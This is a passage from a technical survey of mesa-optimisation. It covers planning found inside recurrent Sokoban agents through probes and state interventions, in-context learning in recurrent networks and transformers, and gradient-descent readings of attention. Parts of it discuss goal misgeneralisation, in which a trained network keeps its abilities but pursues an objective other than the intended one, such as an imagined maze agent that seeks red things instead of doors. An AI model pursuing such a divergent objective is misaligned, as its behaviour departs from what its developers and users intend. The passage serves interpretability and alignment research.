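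Byrnes's doubts therefore apply most strongly to deep searches in small networks. They apply less to shallow searches, or to recurrent networks with a more suitable structure and extra computation steps. Byrnes agreed that the question deserved a more detailed investigation, which researchers have since carried out in experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Learning, search and a different objective

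The dispute mixed claims that need different evidence. The frozen-weights test is enough to show that a network learns in its state, and results from recurrent networks between 2001 and 2018 support this claim well, at least for tasks like those in training.

The claim that a network searches is about its internal computation. To support it, researchers would have to identify the options the network considers, find where it represents their values, and show that changing those values changes its choice. None of the recurrent experiments available in 2020 did this.

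The bandit experiments provide little evidence on the claim that matters most for safety, which is that a network pursues an objective different from the one it was trained on. Agents trained on linked levers did worse on independent ones, but this can be explained without any change of goal. An agent still pursuing reward can choose badly if it makes a wrong assumption about the levers and so misreads the evidence.

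Altering the reward input is a slightly closer parallel to the red doors. In training, this input always matched the reward the agent received. In one of the 2018 dopamine simulations, the researchers lowered the corresponding input so that it no longer matched the true payout, and the network chose the affected lever less. But the network had no other information about the payout, so an agent with exactly the right goal would have been misled in the same way. A useful test would give the network other reliable evidence of the payout and see whether it still followed the false input.

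A network can also learn a wrong goal without mesa-optimisation in the strict sense or inner learning. Participants in these discussions pointed to a small feed-forward network that was trained in a simulated world of chests and keys and learned to go to the nearest key. It runs no explicit search and has no state to learn in, yet its apparent goal can still differ from the intended one. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-authored the 2019 paper and led the comparison of LSTMs with Bayes-optimal agents, also moved towards this view. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik still recommended a shorter post on the paper's ideas more than a year after writing it, partly because it "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation".

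### How the term is used in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 definition is still in use. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines mesa-optimisation as training that produces a learned optimiser with its own objective. It discusses the idea under goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The chests-and-keys network shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur without a learned optimiser, though discussing the two together is natural for safety work.

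Some authors define mesa-optimisation as always involving a wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, describes it as learned models becoming internal optimisers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. By this definition, the agent that correctly seeks doors of any colour would not be a mesa-optimiser even if it searched, whereas Hubinger and colleagues would call it a robustly aligned one. The paper also states as fact that training on diverse tasks favours compact algorithms with internal search. In 2019 this was a hypothesis supported by a toy model, and the recurrent agents did not confirm it.

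Related terms have moved further from their original meanings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that "inner misalignment" sometimes means the gap between the Bayes-optimal solution and the solution that training finds. Almost every trained network is misaligned in this sense. Duan and colleagues' GRU would be misaligned on the 50-lever game because it played less well than it could have, even without a second objective.

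Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes to detect mesa-optimisers with a measure of agency. The measure combines curiosity, which concerns prediction and novelty, with empowerment, the amount of control a system's actions give it. The closer a network came to an ideal agent by this measure, the more it would count as a mesa-optimiser. This could help find systems that seek control, but it differs from the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser. A network that searched carefully for the best lever in a bandit game might meet that definition even if it had little empowerment.

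Machine learning researchers also use "mesa-optimisation" in a more technical and less alarming sense. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) cites two papers by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) and *MesaNet* (2026). In this sense, the inner optimisation is a small fitting problem that the network solves as it reads a sequence. An LSTM that reduced its squared error on $y = wx$ by correcting an estimate in its state could therefore count as a mesa-optimiser, even though it has no plans and no goal beyond better prediction.

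## 2019 to 2026: search found inside trained recurrent networks

The 2020 dispute lacked evidence from inside a network. Much of the evidence since then comes from recurrent agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Nobody built these agents to plan, and their training was model-free, but researchers have found planned routes for the boxes in the agents' state. They have also traced how one network extends a route, abandons it and settles on another.

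### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with four boxes and four target squares. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step.

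Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network on this game in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). An ordinary LSTM's state is a list of numbers, while a convolutional LSTM's state is a stack of grids, called channels, laid out like the level. Each value depends mainly on the 3 × 3 patch of squares around it, and the network applies the same weights at every square. The state at one position can therefore describe the matching square of the board.

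The version that later studies examined most has three such layers with 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers three times before every move. With $i_t$ for the encoded picture of the level and $f_\theta$ for one pass through the layers, the state after step $t$ is

$$
s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)
$$

This gives the network nine layers of computation per move. It contains no rules of the game and no planning procedure.

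After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. Three networks designed for planning solved between 56% and 84%. A plain LSTM with the same number of layers and repeats solved 74%, so the grid-shaped state probably made a large difference.

### Time to think

A Sokoban agent sees the whole puzzle from the start, so waiting gives it no new information. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps before their first move. The agents then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a plain LSTM did not improve. The gain must have come from extra computation on the same picture. Bandit experiments cannot isolate this effect, because every pull also brings new evidence.

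However, the further computation may not be search. Information in a DRC mostly travels between neighbouring squares, so distant parts of a level need several updates to affect each other. Many kinds of procedure might therefore benefit from a delay. The paper deliberately defined planning by behaviour, such as making good use of extra time, and did not specify the mechanism.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC for two billion steps and examined how extra thinking steps changed its play. Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Without them, in the levels that it solved only with the extra steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, apparently taking a quick reward that prevented it from solving the rest of the level.

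The agent often walked in a small circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward. Forcing it to think for six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles. The researchers then trained agents that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving, and these agents replaced much of the pacing with standing still. Most of the pacing gave the network time to improve its plan, so it was probably worth the penalty rather than a sign of indifference to it.

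### Reading a plan from the state

Researchers looked for plans directly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent itself would next step onto the square.

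The probe computes a score for each answer $k$ from the 32 cell-state values $g_{x,y}$ at one square in one layer:

$$
l_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y}
$$

The probe then picks the answer with the highest score. The correct answers used in training come from what the agent does later in the episode. With only 160 weights, the probe has little capacity to solve Sokoban by itself. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the level, and it did far worse. The agent's state therefore contained predictions that a simple probe could not read from the board.

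Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes in 2024 on the hardest set of levels. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false and missed predictions and is 100% for a perfect probe. The box probe scored 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. The box probe could predict more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead.

Reading the probes after every pass through the layers shows how the plan forms. In the examples Bush and colleagues present, routes extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time, until they meet, which is known as bidirectional search. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another part of the level. A few passes later, the agent had switched to a longer route that worked. In another level, the agent planned to push two boxes to the same target, then reassigned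 one of them.

The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make the plans easy to see. They also ran a more systematic test, in which a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earned an immediate reward but blocked the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridors were two squares long, but three when they were 14 squares long. One would expect this if the plan had to grow back from the far end before the agent could recognise the trap.

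### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the state and watched what the agent did. To make the network represent answer $k$ at a square, they added the probe's own weights to the state there:

$$
g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k
$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long route after this change, and the percentage when random vectors of similar size were added instead.

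| Layer changed | Agent's walk | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

When the researchers read the plan again after the change, it usually followed the long route too. Similar changes could also help the agent. With no thinking time, it failed all of another 200 corridor levels, but adding a direction vector at the right square let it solve many of them, and so did extra thinking time.

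In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested single pushes in ordinary hard levels, making the smallest change to the network's state that would raise a probe's score to a set value. Changing the box plan redirected the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if the agent could be steered in any one of the three other directions. When the researchers stopped interfering, the agent usually dropped the bad plan they had given it and formed a better one. This replanning and the failures on pushes that would have trapped the box suggest that the network checks its plans, although the researchers warned that contradictory information elsewhere in the state might also explain some of the failures.

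### How a route grows and dies

The probes show what the plan is but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the 2024 network and found that they could read the plan without probes. Of the 96 channels in the hidden state, 59 represent future movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover ten to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store plans to push two different boxes across the same square at different times.

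Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the movement channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

The memory cell that made LSTMs successful in 2001 matters less here. Replacing the old cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The network therefore preserves its plan mainly by passing it repeatedly through the hidden state.

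A route begins when weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the movement channels in the squares next to them. Other weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, copy this activation one square further along. Forward kernels start from boxes, backward kernels start from targets, and weaker kernels turn corners. Because the kernels shift activation one square in the direction of the move, they encode where a push takes a box. They therefore act as part of a model of the game, even though the network was never trained to predict the result of a push.

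Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels. The same kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it. As a simplified example, suppose a route covers three squares, each with a value of 0.6, and ends at a wall whose value stays at −1. At every update, each square takes the average of its own value and the next square's.

| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Wall |
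|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.95 | −1 |

After five updates, the whole route is negative and another can replace it. The real kernels are more complicated, but the researchers confirmed the principle by making the negative values at a wall positive. The network then stopped backtracking and planned a route through the wall. They made the same change at points in 512 levels where part of a route had collapsed next to a negative square. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

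When two workable routes leave the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the route that started slightly stronger remains. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

This account also explained a known failure of the 2024 network, which could handle larger boards once the researchers had replaced its final layers but failed on zigzag levels bigger than 15 × 15. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that the activation faded as a route grew longer. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network could solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

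The account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level can alter the plan.

### Options, scores and an objective

The 2025 paper concludes that this network is a mesa-optimiser. It calls the network "agentic" because the network plans actions, unlike one that only fits a formula to data. The 2019 definition requires options, a way of scoring them and an internal objective, and the evidence that the network has each of these varies in strength.

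There is good evidence that the network represents several options at once. Work done after 2024 found two complete routes in its channels at the same time, and the connections that select between them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign of several plans at once in the same network, and had concluded with low confidence that it did not search. The network holds pieces of many routes on one map, where they join or disappear, instead of keeping a list of whole plans. This avoids trying thousands of sequences one by one. Byrnes's doubts about tree search in a plain LSTM are compatible with this, since the network that searches has a state shaped like the board and does extra computation before each move.

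The 2024 study also looked for a number that measured how good each plan was but found none. It found no relation between the thinking time a level needed and the work it required from A\*, a standard search algorithm. According to the later paper, the score is spread along the route. Targets raise the activation, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activation. Changing the values at a wall changed which route the network chose, which is the kind of evidence that was missing in 2020.

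But the same activations represent both the route and its score. Strengthening a route's activation raises its score and also makes the route more a part of the plan, so the two effects are hard to separate. The evaluation is also crude. It rules out blocked routes and usually resolves conflicts, but in one level the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target.

The claim that the network has an objective has the weakest support. Bush and colleagues tested their agent on levels without the agent's own figure, where no action could have any effect. The network still represented routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels it later lost them. It also represented such routes in levels with five or six boxes instead of four. The planning process therefore tends to connect boxes with targets even in situations far from those in training.

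Weights that start routes at every target can produce this tendency without any separate representation of the goal. Several channels do mark the positions of targets. In 2024 the researchers also tried to change which target the agent would fill next, using a probe that predicted it, but succeeded in at most 13.2% of cases. That probe concerned the order in which the agent fills targets, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether the network represents the overall goal. A more direct test would make the network represent a target on an empty square and check whether it then plans to push a box there.

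The network therefore searches in a meaningful sense, and its search affects what it does. Whether it fully meets the 2019 definition depends on how literally one takes the requirement for an explicit objective. It qualifies if activation that flows out from targets is enough. A stricter reading requires an objective that the network uses to score finished options, and nobody has found one in it.

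### Whether the objective departs from the reward

In the version by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, so a short route is worth more than a long one. They argue that the values in the movement channels do not reflect this difference. In their account, the network prefers short routes only because routes grow at a limited speed and short ones usually connect first.

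They tested this in a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. Before the agent started, they wrote both routes into its state, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reached the decision point with stronger activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. They conclude that the network's objective is to find a workable route quickly, rather than a short one. On this reading, its objective differs harmlessly from the training reward.

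The result is also compatible with an imperfect or unusual method of pursuing the original objective. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, extends all routes one step at a time and stops when the first one arrives. It never compares lengths, because this order guarantees that the first route to arrive is the shortest. If someone gave it a long, nearly complete route, it could return that route too, but this wouldn't mean it had a different goal. The experiment shows that the network does not store length as part of a route's score, but not whether the cause is a different objective or a shortcut in the search.

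Like the agents of 2016, the network outputs an estimate of its future reward. In 2024, a probe applied to the network's state across the whole board recovered at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate. The network probably produces the estimate by counting the squares the agent plans to walk on. The researchers found no sign that it uses the estimate to compare routes.

Even in the unusual Sokoban levels, the agent's plans led from boxes to targets, as training had rewarded. The experiments therefore do not show a departure from the training goal as serious as that of the imagined maze agent, which sought red things instead of doors. To test for one, researchers could train agents on levels where every target shares some irrelevant feature, such as being next to a wall, and then test them on levels where the targets lack that feature and other squares have it. Because the plan is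 readable, researchers could see before the agent moved whether its routes led to the targets or to the squares with the feature.

### Other networks and later work

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues also examined a ResNet, a deep network that carries no state from one step to the next. A box probe on its activations scored 84.5%, close to the score for the DRC. The ResNet computed its plan from scratch at every step, and the plan improved from the early to the middle layers. A network can therefore represent a long plan without recurrence, but recurrence lets it keep improving the plan over time. A smaller DRC with one layer and one pass per move also improved its plan when given thinking time, but it mostly planned over short distances.

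Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and preliminary evidence in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Sokoban is unusually favourable for learning to plan, because its rules are local, the whole level is visible, and boxes and targets give routes natural start and end points.

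*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the earlier idea of repeating some layers before each output, and proposes a minimal recurrent network that does this. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) separates the Sokoban findings into distinct claims, for example that the state predicts several steps ahead and that the agent revises a route that is blocked or worse than an alternative. Researchers could use this list to compare other agents, some of which might represent a plan without revising it.

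The strongest evidence for search and the strongest evidence for inner learning come from different networks, trained on different kinds of task. A Sokoban agent uses its state to work out the consequences of what it can already see. The bandit agents of 2016 used theirs to accumulate evidence about what was hidden from them, and the findings above do not show that they search.

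## 2021 to 2026: memory size, transformers and recurrent layers that take gradient steps

How much a network can learn with fixed weights depends partly on how much its state can hold. In 2021, Kirsch and Schmidhuber argued that ordinary recurrent networks have far too little state for their number of weights, and later comparisons with transformers mostly support this claim. Researchers also returned to the question of mesa-optimisation, because some small transformers seem to learn by a procedure that resembles gradient descent. Several newer recurrent layers are explicitly designed to take gradient steps.

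### More weights than memory

In a fully connected recurrent network with $N$ units, the size of the state is proportional to $N$, but the number of recurrent weights is proportional to $N^2$. An LSTM with 64 cells and 64 inputs has 33,024 weights and 128 numbers in its state, or 258 weights per state number. With 128 cells and 128 inputs, the ratio rises to 514.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber argued that this imbalance makes it harder to learn a general learning algorithm. The weights have to encode the algorithm, which can be very short. Gradient descent, for example, is a one-line rule. With so many spare weights, meta-training can instead store solutions to the training tasks, and the network then overfits those tasks. Everything the network learns about a new task also has to fit into the small state. A linear classifier for 28 × 28 pictures in ten classes has 7,850 adjustable numbers, far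 more than the 128 in the example.

Their design of many tiny LSTMs with shared weights reverses the ratio, because each extra LSTM adds state but no weights. The system had about 2,400 weights and 257,200 numbers in its state, or about 107 for each weight.

Besides training this design to copy backpropagation, they trained it from scratch. The system started from a random state and saw 500 handwritten digits one at a time, and an evolutionary search adjusted the shared weights to reduce its total error. On new digits, the trained system learned faster than gradient descent that also took one example at a time. It could also learn to classify pictures of clothing, whereas an ordinary recurrent meta-learner trained on the same digits overfitted heavily. A version trained on more varied tasks coped with shuffled pixels, and with picture sizes and numbers of classes absent from its training.

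To see how the system learned, the researchers showed it twenty digits, two of each kind in a row. When it got the first of a pair wrong, it almost always got the second right, with high confidence. Gradient descent made many mistakes on the same twenty digits. So although this design can represent backpropagation, meta-training produced a different procedure, which quickly links a new picture to its label.

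The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of state size, because sharing the weights also forces the system to treat every connection in the same way. The design also needs a lot of computation, on the order of $WN^2$ operations per example when LSTMs of state size $N$ replace $W$ weights. The researchers had tested it only on small problems.

### A memory that grows with the sequence

A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each item in a sequence, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current item's query with the keys of the items so far and averages those items' values, giving more weight to better matches. It keeps all the keys and values, so its memory grows with the sequence, whereas a recurrent network has to fit what it remembers into a state of fixed size.

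In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues tested whether this larger memory helps with learning to learn. They made many tasks from one set of handwritten digits by mixing the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffling the labels. After meta-training, each learner saw 99 labelled examples of a new task and classified the hundredth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 10%. Ordinary gradient descent had no meta-training.

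| Learner | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Colour photographs (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 |
| Tiny LSTMs with shared weights | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 |

The plain LSTM learned very little, but the tiny LSTMs did better than the transformer on all four datasets. A network can therefore learn such tasks without attention, the transformer's method of comparing queries with keys.

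The researchers then varied the state size of several architectures. Those with the same state size performed similarly, even when they had very different numbers of weights. This is the most direct evidence for the 2021 argument, though it is a correlation across a limited set of designs and one family of tasks.

A large state was not enough either. With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them. With more, it learned to identify which training task it was facing, and it learned to handle new tasks only when trained on at least 8,192. Even then, training could appear stuck for about 35,000 steps before the loss suddenly fell. Using one fixed order of labels for part of each training batch removed this delay, apparently because the network could first memorise something easy.

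In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied networks that nobody had explicitly trained to learn from examples. Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either store the labels in its weights or read them from the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the character to classify had already appeared three times. The test used two unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, so the network had to rely on the sequence.

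Transformers learned to do this if most training sequences were bursty and there were many different characters. Recurrent networks and LSTMs with the same depth, width and number of weights never did better than chance, even after a broad search over training settings. They were also worse than the transformer at storing labels in their weights, so a tendency to memorise does not explain their failure.

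The plain LSTM of 2016 had scored above chance on characters from the same collection, but it was trained with labels that were reshuffled in every episode. Chan and colleagues also did not match the state sizes of the models they compared. At their standard size of 12 layers and width 64, a transformer holds about 26,000 numbers in its keys and values by the end of a 17-item sequence, while an LSTM of the same depth and width holds 1,536 in its state.

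### Recurrent networks that do learn in context

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) contradicted the finding that recurrent networks could not learn this task at all. In a larger comparison, *Is attention required for ICL?*, they trained thirteen architectures, including a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM. When they repeated the experiment with bursty sequences, all three recurrent networks learned in context in their best runs. The networks still failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to lucky training settings.

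They also tested the architectures on recalling pairs, fitting linear functions and sorting points into clusters. Every architecture could learn the easier versions from examples in its input. On the hardest linear functions, two transformers and two newer architectures, Mamba and RetNet, matched ridge regression after 31 examples, the most in any training sequence. On longer sequences, the transformers got worse, while the GRU and the LSTM became competitive. A fixed-size state can therefore help when sequences are longer than in training, perhaps because networks with such a state rely more on recent items.

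*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) found that a GRU and a transformer trained on a simple artificial language reached nearly the same loss at each position in the sequence, and that both improved suddenly during training. In transformers, researchers associate this sudden improvement with induction heads, components that find an earlier appearance of the current item and copy what followed it. A GRU cannot contain an induction head because it cannot look back at earlier items, so it must have learned in some other way.

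The training method may explain some of the failures. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) avoids sending errors back through a long chain of steps. A transformer first learns to compress the past into a memory that helps predict the future. The recurrent network then learns to update this memory one step at a time, using the transformer's memories as targets, and finally trains briefly on its own memories. On all five artificial tasks, including one that required learning modular arithmetic from examples, networks trained this way did better than networks trained with backpropagation through time. They still could not fully solve the pair-recall task. The networks in these tests used transformer components to compute each update, so the result applies only indirectly to LSTMs.

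Different tasks also make different demands on memory. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, compared transformers with state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba. In these models the new state is a linear function of the old one, plus new input. The comparison used noisy linear regression and counted the total excess error over a whole sequence:

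- When a network only has to keep an estimate up to date, the simplest recurrent layer does as well as possible for any method that weights examples purely by their age. The simplest attention layer does worse.
- When an answer arrives several steps after its input, both kinds of network can connect the two, but the recurrent one needs less memory.
- When a network has to find an earlier item by its content, attention has the advantage, and a recurrent network needs to be exponentially wider to match it.

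The last result fits the image experiments, where the network has to find the earlier pictures that resemble the current one. It also helps explain why LSTMs did well on sine waves, where a few running totals are enough.

### Gradient descent inside transformers

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gave the first evidence that attention can carry out gradient descent. It showed how to choose the weights of one attention layer so that the layer computes the result of a gradient step on a regression problem. The construction uses linear attention, which weights each value by the dot product of query and key. Standard transformers use softmax attention, which exponentiates these products and rescales the results to add up to 1, so that the best matches receive most of the weight.

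Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the idea to networks trained only to predict the next item. In the simplest case, each item $s_{i+1}$ is a fixed matrix times the item before it, with a different matrix for every sequence. To predict well, the network has to estimate the matrix. Let $\Phi$ be the estimate, with the squared error so far as its objective:

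$$
L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2
$$

Starting from $\Phi = 0$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$
\Phi = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}\, s_i^{\top}, \qquad \Phi s_t = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}\,(s_i \cdot s_t)
$$

The expression on the right is the prediction for the next item. Linear attention computes the same expression when $s_t$ is the query, each earlier $s_i$ is a key and the item after $s_i$ is the corresponding value. The layer never has to compute $\Phi$ explicitly, which is only implicit in the keys and values.

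One step usually gives a poor estimate. The paper shows that a deeper network can first use several layers to transform the data, so that a single step lands close to the least-squares solution. It reports that trained transformers contain a gradient-based mechanism of this kind and learn from each sequence with nearly optimal efficiency. The same mechanism lets them learn new tasks from examples in their input. Von Oswald and colleagues called it a mesa-optimiser because training produced it.

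The construction requires each position to hold both an item and the one before it, so if the theory is right, early layers should copy items forward. The researchers confirmed this with linear probes, which recovered the previous item almost perfectly from the first attention layer's output. This is only modest evidence that the model uses gradient descent, since an induction head also begins by copying the previous item forward.

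### Objections to the gradient-descent reading

One objection is that the mechanism depends on the training data, even in a very simple network. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that training leads a one-layer linear transformer to one step of gradient descent only if the first items of the sequences satisfy a certain condition. The data must satisfy a stronger condition for the network to also recover the process that generated the sequences.

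Linear attention may also be a poor guide to real transformers. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied regression problems in which neighbouring inputs resemble each other. When the final question also resembled the latest examples, softmax attention benefited far more than linear attention. Softmax attention can concentrate on the most informative examples, an advantage that the linear theory does not capture because linear attention can use only totals over all the examples.

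Gradient descent is one of several inner procedures that transformers can learn. Gibson and colleagues analysed small transformers trained to predict symbols instead of continuous values, and found that they used an induction head or identified a stored process.

Other objections concern the word "mesa-optimiser". In the discussion under *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the earlier of the two papers, one participant argued that the networks fit the 2019 definition because they use an optimisation algorithm to reduce a particular loss. Another replied that the definition requires an objective explicitly represented inside the system, and these networks have none. A general gradient-descent program can compute the gradient of any loss, whereas the attention layer contains only the gradient formula for squared error, which would have to be changed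 for another loss, such as absolute error. On this view, calling the layer an optimiser is not very informative, because one can invent a function that any given program's output maximises.

The first participant found this requirement reasonable but hard to make precise. If changing a single internal number switched a network from squared to absolute error, it would be unclear whether the change had redirected an optimiser or replaced one formula with another. The participant suspected there is no sharp boundary between the two.

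The search part of the definition raises a similar problem, because the layer in the construction searches only if a single gradient step counts as a search. Johannes von Oswald joined the discussion and agreed that the earlier paper's explanation of inner workings was limited to attention-only transformers on simple problems.

### The delta rule

Linear attention can also run as a recurrent network. Since $v_i(k_i \cdot q)$ equals $(v_i k_i^{\top})q$, the layer can add up the products $v_i k_i^{\top}$ in a matrix $S$ and discard the individual keys and values. At each step it updates the matrix and reads from it:

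$$
S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output} = S_t q_t
$$

This matrix state also reduces the imbalance between weights and memory. If keys and values have 64 numbers each, $S$ holds 4,096 numbers. Computing the queries, keys and values from a 64-number input takes 12,288 weights, or three for each number in the state, compared with 258 in the LSTM of the same width.

But simple addition never removes anything. If a key arrives first with the value 3 and later with the value 5, the memory returns 8 (assuming the key has length 1). A better update would first check what the memory returns for the key and then correct the error. Half the squared error is

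$$
\ell(S) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert Sk - v \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(\sum_j S_{ij}k_j - v_i\Big)^2
$$

Only row $i$ of the matrix affects the $i$-th term of the sum, so the derivative with respect to a single entry is

$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S_{ij}} = (Sk - v)_i\, k_j
$$

Collecting these derivatives in a matrix gives $(Sk - v)k^{\top}$. One gradient step of size $\beta$ is therefore

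$$
S_{\text{new}} = S - \beta\,(Sk - v)\,k^{\top}
$$

This is the delta rule. When $S$, $k$ and $v$ are single numbers, it is the correction from the scalar example, with $\beta = 0.2$. For a key of length 1, the memory's new answer is

$$
S_{\text{new}}k = Sk - \beta\,(Sk - v) = (1 - \beta)\,Sk + \beta v
$$

With $\beta = 1$ the new value completely replaces the old one, and with $\beta = 0$ nothing changes. The step size $\beta$ therefore acts like an LSTM's gates, and a network can compute a new $\beta$ for each item.

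One step corrects the answer for the current key but can make the answers for other keys less accurate. Suppose the memory is empty and must learn to return 1 for the key (1, 0) and then 0 for the key (0.6, 0.8). With $\beta = 1$, the first step gives $S = (1, 0)$. This returns 0.6 for the second key, so the next step subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving $S = (0.64, -0.48)$. The memory now correctly returns 0 for the second key, but it returns 0.64 instead of 1 for the first.

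| Update | Final memory | Answer to the first key (should be 1) | Answer to the second key (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Delta rule | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Least squares over both pairs | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the last method. At each step it finds the matrix that best fits all the pairs so far, with a small penalty on large entries:

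$$
S_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1}
$$

This is ridge regression, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The standard recursive least squares method updates the inverse at each step, so the layer needs only two matrices of fixed size. The researchers designed the layer partly to test their hypothesis. If transformers use many layers to approximate this solution, one layer that computes it directly should be able to replace them. They found that combining a mesa-layer with a softmax layer generally worked better than using mesa-layers alone.

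### Recurrent layers that take gradient steps

DeltaNet, an earlier design by Schlag and colleagues, has the delta rule built in and takes one gradient step per item. Many later layers extend it. In a taxonomy of these designs, Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, point out that DeltaNet cannot forget quickly. The reason is easiest to see when the rule is written as

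$$
S_{\text{new}} = S\,(I - \beta k k^{\top}) + \beta v k^{\top}
$$

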